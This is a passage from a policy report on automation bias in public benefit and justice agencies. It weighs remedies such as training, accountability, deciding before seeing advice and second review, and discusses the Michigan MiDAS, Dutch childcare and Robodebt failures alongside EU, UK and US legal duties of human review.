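Planted errors carry the same risk as warnings, because people who repeatedly see a tool make mistakes may stop trusting it when it is right. An agency would have to mix right and wrong advice in training at roughly the real rate, or tell trainees that errors are more common in training than at work. Closed files would also be safer than live claims, where an unnoticed planted error could lead to someone losing a benefit.

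Training with feedback requires cases with a known correct answer. Experts can verify old unemployment claims, but closed files often have no such answer. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) point out that research on training has mostly used tasks with a known answer, where the AI predicts the same thing the person is trying to decide. They argue that decisions in social work, criminal justice and healthcare are often not like this. The Allegheny score, for example, predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but if a child was never removed, that does not show that sending an investigator was a mistake. They propose instead training people to weigh a prediction against information they have and the model lacks.

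*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that Allegheny's call screeners had little or no opportunity to learn about their tool or how to work with it. The researchers were designing training materials with the workers, including the goals and measures of success. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, got three hours of training, but some still misunderstood what went into the algorithm's score. Iriss, in a review of AI in social work, calls for training in AI literacy but says nobody has adequately explored how AI affects over-reliance in individual practice.

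Some claims for training go beyond the evidence. AEI, the think tank, reports that brief training in judging one's own skills helps workers know when to trust AI. It cites data on 732 people, in which those who judged their skills accurately became 20% more productive with AI, while the overconfident and the underconfident gained less. This does not show that an overconfident worker would gain as much after a course. Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, so training that taught workers when to trust AI would address a real weakness.

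### Why the West Point comparison is not a test of training

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants saw images of aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether each belonged to their own side. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

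| Easier images with AI advice | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages are shares of all trials in each column, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%.

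The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably unreliable. The paper describes these trials as ones where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets would have received any AI advice. About half of that advice should have been correct, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. The count probably includes cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. If so, the similar rates do not show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

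The gap in following wrong advice is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that training protected the cadets. Every cadet went through the academy's programme, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with, and the groups differed in many other ways.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Countries | 1 | 9 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
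| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Index of AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, and the gap remained. They could not adjust for cadets' motivation to identify aircraft correctly, or for what young people everywhere learned about AI's mistakes between 2022 and 2025. In the adjusted analysis, people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, though other parts of their education could still have done so. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap.

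A proper test would train a random half of the cadets first and give everyone the aircraft task before the other half began training. An agency could stagger training for new caseworkers in the same way, since few agencies can train all their recruits in the same week. Comparing staff who volunteered for a course with staff who did not would repeat the problem, because the volunteers may have been more careful to begin with.

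Experience on the job may not help either. In Allegheny County, new screeners were as good as experienced ones at making up for scores that were too low, and years of service made little difference to the Los Angeles caseworkers' scores.

### Accountability for the decision or for the way it was made

People who share a task tend to feel less responsible for it and put in less effort, and Kupfer and colleagues note that this also happens when the partner is a machine. They cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people responsible for their overall performance checked the automation more and made better decisions.

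Their own instruction about responsibility did not have this effect. Participants who read it felt more responsible, at 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 in the control group, but they did not check significantly more or choose better. The researchers suggest that everyone in a laboratory expects somebody to judge their work, which would hide the effect of a reminder. They also cite studies from 1995 and 1996 in which people performed better when they were answerable for how they decided, but not when answerable for the result. Their instruction combined the two by making people responsible for the decision and telling them to verify the ratings and expect questions about their reasoning.

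Suppose a caseworker is judged only on results, and a child she leaves at home comes to harm. Next time she can protect herself by investigating every family with a high score, whatever the file contains. If her supervisor instead picks closed files at random and asks what evidence she examined and whether it supported her decision, following the score does not protect her, and she can be found to have decided well even in a case that ended badly. Pressure over results can distort how people use a tool. For example, bail judges became stricter before elections, and Swiss caseworkers held extra meetings with the people easiest to place.

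Little other research on accountability among people who work with automation addresses accuracy. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) cites earlier findings that accountability makes workers more engaged and less biased. Its own experiment, with 40 participants, tested resource sharing, so it is little help in judging whether accountable officials catch more wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that affect the strength of automation bias.

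Holding people accountable for catching a tool's errors becomes harder as the tool improves. In an invented example, a thorough check of one file takes ten minutes and always finds an error if there is one. A checker finds an average of one error per 100 minutes of work if the tool is wrong in 10 files out of 100, but only one per 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, if it is wrong in 1 out of 100. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues more generally that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as errors become rarer. It recommends tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look, and warns that requiring human review without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

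### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Many rules, such as New York's for parole denials and Kentucky's for money bail, require officials to explain only their departures from the advice, so agreeing takes less work. In the model of a judge who bears an extra burden for departing from a recommendation, that burden distorts decisions in uncertain cases. If agreeing takes as much work as departing, the part of the distortion caused by the extra work should disappear.

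It is uncertain whether requiring written reasons for agreement would work in practice. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, participants who expected to explain their reasoning checked no more than the control group, but they knew they would be questioned only once, at the end. A hearing officer who has to write "I agree with the draft" on every case will soon do it without thinking. If officers had to cite one fact from the file or testimony that supports the decision and that the tool did not supply, they would find it harder to comply without looking at the evidence. This would take time even in straightforward cases, so an agency might require it only for a random sample.

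Paperwork can change behaviour, as it did when New York police had to complete more of it for each street stop. But that rule made it more work to act, whereas a requirement to justify agreement makes it more work to leave the advice unchanged.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An official who writes down a provisional decision before opening the tool's advice cannot anchor on that advice, at least at first. The official can also compare the two, so a disagreement stands out.

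People who answer before seeing advice also tend to reject good advice that contradicts them. In the pooled experiments described earlier, they did so about two-thirds of the time. If the adjudicator with 50 disagreements switched at the same rates as those people, about 166 of the 200 claims would end up correct, or 83%. That is better than the 80% the adjudicator reached alone, but worse than the 85% the tool would have reached alone and the 86% the adjudicator reached by switching more freely. Everyone in those experiments answered first, so the results do not show how people would behave if they saw the advice at the start.

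People who judge a case before seeing an algorithm's advice can still be misled by it. In a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, experts changed their judgement to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 cases. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The experts had given their first estimates two weeks earlier, so they may not have remembered them, and some estimates would have changed even without the AI.

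Deciding before seeing the algorithm's advice may also affect how officials feel about their work. In a study of personnel selection cited by Kupfer and colleagues, people who saw an automated ranking before the applicants' details were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability than people who saw it afterwards.

This remedy suits officials who have information that the tool lacks, such as referees who have just heard witnesses. It is less suitable for caseworkers answering unfamiliar questions about food-assistance rules, because their first answers are often wrong.

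### A second reviewer

A second official can catch an error that the first one accepted, unless the same advice misleads them both. If the first official accepts 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, for example, the second could still reject some of those 60.

| Second reviewer | Wrong recommendations that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Sees the advice and is as likely as the first official to accept it | 36 |
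| Decides without the advice and gets 60% of such cases right | 24 |

These invented figures assume that the two officials' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. If both accept wrong recommendations for the same reason, such as a misleading letter in the file, almost all 60 could get through. A reviewer can also wrongly disagree with the first official, so the agency needs a way to settle disagreements.

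The best trial of review in a public agency, at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, found that reviewing decisions did not improve how they fared in court, but the trial did not involve algorithmic advice. Adding a reviewer may also lead the first official to put in less effort, for the same reason that sharing a task with a machine does.

### Confidence levels, explanations and links

Confidence levels are meant to help people rely more on advice that is more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they thought the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they did not, but the public responded almost identically to both kinds of adviser. The researchers see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

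In this experiment, though, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the label had no connection with its accuracy. The cadets could not have known this, and it was sensible to rely more on the "tested" adviser, but doing so could not have made them more accurate. Agencies should worry about the same problem. If a benefits tool displays 90% confidence and the rules then change, the staff who pay most attention to the display will make the most mistakes. An agency therefore needs to compare the tool's confidence levels with decided cases regularly.

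In the maze experiments, explanations helped only when they made checking much easier than doing the task alone. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti concluded in a 2025 review that designs work best when they prompt people to verify the output themselves, and that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

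Showing the parts of a score is a simpler alternative to explaining it. Half of the participants in the recruitment experiment saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the first page (181 seconds against 106 for the first job), but they did not check the profiles more or choose significantly better applicants. The paper's abstract recommends less aggregated data as a way to reduce automation bias, but the results do not support this.

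Links to sources should help for the same reason that good explanations do. A caseworker can open a cited rule in seconds, whereas finding it in a manual might take ten minutes. Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles had such links, but the controlled trial left them out, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. Repeating the trial's questions with links for half of the caseworkers would measure it, particularly on the questions with wrong suggestions. Links should reduce errors of commission more than errors of omission, because a link to one rule won't alert anyone to another that the tool overlooked. Links might even increase misplaced trust if people treat a citation as proof and never open it.

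### Direct answers and later errors

The way a tool gives advice might also affect how well people notice its mistakes months later. Spatola (2026) summarises his own research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Assistance that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time than assistance that supported people's own deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people's established reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors.

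That would be a serious problem for an agency, which would see faster work at first and no sign of trouble until the tool failed. But Spatola's article is a commentary and gives no sample sizes, tasks or error rates. He also writes that direct answers "were associated with" greater reliance, so it is unclear whether he assigned people to the formats at random. The idea fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation. But in Los Angeles, caseworkers' agreement with the chatbot did not change significantly over 45 questions, although a single test may be too short for a habit to form.

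A benefits office could test the claim by randomly assigning half of its adjudicators to a tool that states an answer and the other half to a tool that displays the relevant rule and asks for the adjudicator's answer first. After two months, both groups would work through the same closed claims, with some plainly wrong advice included. The office should also compare the groups' speed and accuracy during the two months, since direct answers may produce enough correct decisions to outweigh some later mistakes. Spatola likewise recommends that agencies test whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure to a tool.

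### The evidence for each remedy

| Remedy | Best evidence | From public officials? |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about errors | Kupfer and colleagues: more checking on some measures, no better choices | No, mostly students |
| Practice on the tool's mistakes | Earlier experiments cited by Kupfer and colleagues: people checked more after meeting errors | No |
| General education, including AI | Kahn and colleagues: cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did, but training was not randomized | Army cadets, no civilian officials |
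| Job experience | Allegheny records: new and senior screeners made up for low scores equally well | Yes |
| Accountability for how people decide | Studies from 1995 and 1996 cited by Kupfer and colleagues: better performance than with accountability for results | No |
| Written reasons for agreeing | Indirect: people who expected to explain their choices checked no more | No, mostly students |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Pooled experiments: people kept most correct first answers but rejected most good advice; no comparison group | No |
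| Second review | Veterans' appeals: randomly reviewed drafts fared no better in court; no algorithm involved | Yes |
| Confidence levels | Kahn and colleagues: cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, though the label did not predict accuracy | Army cadets, no civilian officials |
| Explanations | Maze experiments: less over-reliance when the explanation made checking much easier | No |
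| Links to sources | Indirect, from the maze experiments | No |
| Tools that support deliberation instead of giving answers | Spatola's summary of his own research: direct answers went with more reliance and missed errors | Not stated |

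## Failures of human review and the legal duty to provide it

Most remedies for automation bias assume that an official reviews the advice before the agency acts on it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud, usually without any official reviewing the accusations, and more than 20,000 of the accused were innocent. Official inquiries have examined that system and similar failures in the Netherlands and Australia. In each case it matters whether officials deferred to a tool or the agency had nobody checking it.

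### Michigan's fraud findings

The agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When a claimant's record did not match the wages an employer had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. The system could not tell a lie from a mistake. If claimants missed the deadline, it recorded that they had lied. It also found fraud when they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they had not meant to give false information.

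MiDAS then sent people bills for the benefits plus a large penalty. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer her questionnaire, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If people did not pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later acknowledged that most cases from 2013 to 2015 were processed without any human review. A later review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) attributes that review to the state's Auditor General, while Suzanne Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* calls it only a state review.

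Staff decided some cases, but they used the same "logic trees" as the software. Those rules required them to find fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer, which left them no room for judgement that the software could distort. The fault was in the rule, as it was with Louisiana's binding parole score.

The records also show that a staff member's name on a file can be weak evidence of human review. A staff member opened the fraud cases against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the file marks the later steps "batch", the label for automatic changes. Those steps took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

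A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to keep examiners in the process by having them review the decisions MiDAS recommended. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. This would have been safer than no review, but disagreeing would have taken more work than agreeing. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. Examiners working under both policies might well have deferred to bad recommendations.

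Some agency staff did notice problems. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. According to a later opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015 because staff had told her that the system found fraud too often. Employees could see that the number of fraud findings was implausible even though they were not reviewing individual files.

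Claimants could also appeal, first to the agency and then to an administrative law judge. But many learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline had passed, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted by States Newsroom, says that an appeal was the only way to get a person to look at a case, and that the hearing meant little because nobody could explain the system's findings.

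### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs and used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) note in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that the model's criteria included nationality. An employee reviewed the applications the model scored as high-risk, but Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that this employee received no information about why the score was high.

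An employee who knows only that a file is suspicious can look for anything that might justify the suspicion, but cannot check whether it was reasonable. Of the three cases, this one left the most room for automation bias, but it is hard to say how much of the harm the bias caused, because the authority applied its rules extremely harshly to anyone it investigated. A parent who had failed to document a small contribution could have to repay a whole year's benefit. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed legislators and the administrative courts as well as officials. The highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019.

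Discriminatory selection can also do harm when every reviewer is careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that one application in ten is missing a document, regardless of the applicant's nationality. If the model selects 40% of applications from foreign nationals and 10% of those from Dutch citizens for review, and the reviewers make no mistakes, then 4% of foreign applicants and 1% of Dutch applicants will lose their benefits.

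### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had under-reported their income while receiving benefits. It compared the income they had declared each fortnight with the yearly total held by the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the scheme treated the yearly total as if they had earned it evenly across the year.

A person might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, the $13,000 total comes to $500 each, so the person appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits. Michigan's agency also spread earnings this way when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

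Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, government officers investigated when a welfare recipient's reported income differed from tax records, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt passed that work to the people accused of being overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

The main failure was the absence of review, and some of the people who saw the errors lacked the power to stop them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that staff were raising wrong debts. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose work resembled that of hearing officers, overturned debts because an average did not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, where a judge could have settled the question for everyone.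 It kept using averages until November 2019, so the rulings helped only the people who appealed.

### Why case histories cannot establish bias

Inquiries examine systems that failed badly enough to cause an outcry. If reviewers at another agency caught 95 of every 100 wrong accusations, there would probably be no inquiry, so these cases cannot show how often review fails.

These cases also lack a comparison group. Without a risk score, Dutch employees working under the same harsh rules might have penalised just as many of the parents they checked. An inquiry can establish who knew what and whether the agency broke the law, but it can seldom establish whether an employee believed a recommendation, feared a manager or had no time to read the file. The scandals may also have changed the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In the experiment that took place just after the childcare affair,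 Dutch civil servants followed advice from an algorithm less often than advice from human experts.

The inquiries are better evidence about what the officials were able to do. A person can correct an error only with access to the facts, authority to disagree and an opportunity to act before the harm occurs. In Michigan, nobody reviewed most cases. The Dutch employees did not know the reason for the score, and Australian compliance officers had no authority over the method.

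### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, names automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act names no other psychological bias, and they know of no earlier EU law that mentions one.

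Their main criticism is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the wrong party, since it binds only the system's provider. An agency that buys the system (a "deployer") only has to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Automation bias also depends on reviewers' motivation and working conditions, which the provider does not control.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that often nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been, so it is difficult to prove that bias occurred. A provider might comply by adding a warning to the screen, but a general warning led student recruiters to check more without improving their choices. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

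According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the Act may not apply to systems like those in Michigan and Australia, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Michigan court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central error was a simple average. An agency could therefore automate a harmful rule without having to provide human oversight under the Act. The Dutch model, which learned from past applications, would probably fall within the definition.

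### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It covers simple programs as well as AI. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions and protects the person's interests.

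Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read narrowly, that word would let an agency avoid the article by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan almost every time.

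Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, an algorithm's advice can count as a decision if staff defer to it. If a benefits office denied nearly every claim that its software scored as risky, a claimant could argue that the software had made the decision, regardless of who signed the letter. The argument is less certain for a public agency that produces its own scores, because the ruling concerned two separate companies.

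Courts will also need a way to tell whether officials draw strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement would not settle this. Better evidence would be how often officials depart from the tool when the file contradicts it, how long they spend on each case and whether they can see the underlying facts. The UK has moved towards such questions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that treat a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

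### Judicial review in the UK

A person can also ask a UK court to review whether a public body acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson identify existing grounds for review that could apply when an official relies too heavily on software, although courts had not yet used them this way when the paper was written.

An official must take relevant considerations into account. A caseworker who considers a risk score but ignores a doctor's letter may have failed to do so. An official must also not "fetter" their discretion, which means giving up a choice that the law requires them to make. In *Lavender*, a 1970 case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, a housing minister in effect let the agriculture minister decide a planning application. An official who approves every recommendation without thinking has arguably handed the choice to a program in the same way.

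The remaining ground is the duty of inquiry, under which officials must take reasonable steps to find out the facts they need. This may be the best ground for challenging automation bias, because a claimant would not have to prove what the official believed. It could be enough to show that a wage record looked wrong and the official never asked about it. The claimant would still need evidence of what the official saw and did, which many agencies do not record.

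Judicial review mostly controls how officials decide. A court that finds a fault will usually tell the agency to decide again, and the new decision may be the same. Judicial review is therefore a limited measure of accuracy, but it gives agencies a reason to record what their staff checked.

### Human-review rules for US benefits

American rules on human review differ between programmes. In September 2015, a federal Labor Department official told Michigan's unemployment insurance agency that a fraud finding requires a complete investigation and an opportunity for the claimant to respond, and that an automated system may not make the finding. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. In November, the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken the federal rules.

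Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The Labor Department's requirement is stronger, because an employee might satisfy Michigan's ban by clicking "approve" on a flagged case without investigating it.

Federal food assistance rules reserve eligibility decisions for state employees hired on merit. States must also meet deadlines for deciding applications, so an understaffed agency has a strong incentive to automate as much of each decision as it can.

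The Constitution's guarantee of due process offers a further protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. But the protection is weaker when an agency tries to recover benefits it has already paid. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 ruling available on FindLaw, an appeals court held that two supervisors were immune from claims by four people whom Michigan had accused. The four had received notices and a right to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices met the constitutional standard.

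### Whether a duty to review is worth having

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green gives the main argument against relying on laws that require human review. Green, who ran the early risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 policies and argues that they depend on people reliably spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff.

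Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The public would then have a say in whether an agency goes ahead. He does not propose full automation.

The evidence on officials is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Screeners in Allegheny County made up for many risk scores that were too low, while most bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A law that assumes people will catch errors therefore relies on something that is true only in some offices. This supports Green's demand for testing more than it supports the claim that people cannot catch errors.

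Advocates of human oversight sometimes overstate its benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, write that it improves results and reduces harm, and they cite Green's paper in support, although Green argues that oversight usually fails. Their practical advice is more cautious. They say reviewers need time, information and the power to overturn a decision, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows what training reviewers need.

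Review can be worth having even if it catches few errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want an explanation, a chance to answer and an official who is responsible for the result. Gilman argues that ultimate responsibility must stay with agency officials rather than pass to a vendor or its software. A named official who has to give reasons also creates a record that a hearing officer or court can examine. Michigan's claimants lacked such a record, which made the system's errors harder to contest.

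This is a good reason to require review, but it does not make review adequate protection against error. Suppose an agency makes 100 false accusations, ten people appeal, and the hearing officer corrects nine of those cases. The other 91 accusations stand. If staff had reviewed all 100 beforehand and wrongly accepted 60, fewer people would have suffered, even though the staff were much worse than the hearing officer at spotting errors.

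The two purposes also need different tests. If an agency relies on review for accuracy, it should test review as it would any other remedy for automation bias. If the purpose is accountability, the agency should check whether the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and can explain it in terms the claimant can dispute. A reviewer who merely signs the result fails both tests and may be blamed for it.

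### Selecting benefit claims for review in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check. In November 2026 it said that decisions on selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department also says some of the model's criteria must stay secret to protect the benefit system.

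A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld and how the results differed between groups. A minister replied on 22 October that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the reviews check whether payments are correct and are not in themselves fraud investigations. The minister gave no figures on accuracy or differences between groups.

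The promise that staff will decide covers only the second step, after the model has selected whom to review. Anyone it selects has to go through a review, even if their claim is correct. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. As in the Dutch example, careful staff cannot correct a bias in who gets checked.

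The group also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, though that figure covers the review programme, not the new model specifically. Staff who assume a selected claim must contain an error would therefore be wrong about four times in five.

It is unclear from the published statements whether staff see the model's reasons or know that it chose the claim. The department could test for deference by mixing the model's selections with randomly chosen claims and not telling staff which were which. A second team would review a comparable mix with the model's selections marked. If the second team found more errors in those selections than the first team did, an expert could check whether the errors were real. The random claims would also show how much better than chance the model is at finding errors.

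### Finding food-assistance errors in US states

American states have a new financial reason to reduce errors in food assistance. CBS News reports in *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* that from October 2027, states with high payment error rates will have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has always covered. The threshold is 6%, and the national rate in the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, according to Blake. Several states have bought software to help reduce these errors.

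| State | What the software does | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Flags possible errors before a worker approves a case | Not reported | 17,500 reviews in three months found $150,000 in possible errors |
| Nevada | Gives suspected errors a risk score so that workers can start with the likeliest | About $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months |
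| West Virginia | Same software as Nevada's | Nearly $900,000 | Full operation expected by early 2027 |
| Florida | Meant to find and correct wrong decisions | $4 million | None yet |

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that workers still make the decisions. Michigan's figures average less than $9 in possible errors per review, and the state has not disclosed how often its software flags a correct case. Nevada says its software has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, which would be hard to verify without re-examining the denied cases.

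False flags are likely to be common if the software looks for something rare, a problem Gilman raises about fraud detection. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of its flags will be false. Payment errors are far more common than fraud, so a smaller share of flags would be false for an equally accurate tool that looks only for errors. But the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department told legislators that its tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the federal error rate does not measure fraud and includes honest mistakes and underpayments.

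The error rate also gives workers a reason to defer to flags, because it counts payments that are too high or too low but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turns away. Approving an application that was correctly flagged may raise the state's error rate, while rejecting one that was wrongly flagged leaves the rate unchanged, even though a family loses its food assistance. Managers who want a lower rate could therefore reward staff for accepting bad flags. A state could counter this by reviewing a random sample of denials as strictly as it reviews payments.

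WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) says Florida's effort appears to have had the opposite of its intended effect, because the state's unofficial error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61%. The figures do not support that conclusion, since they cover payments up to May 2026 and the state signed its contract with the software vendor on 11 September.
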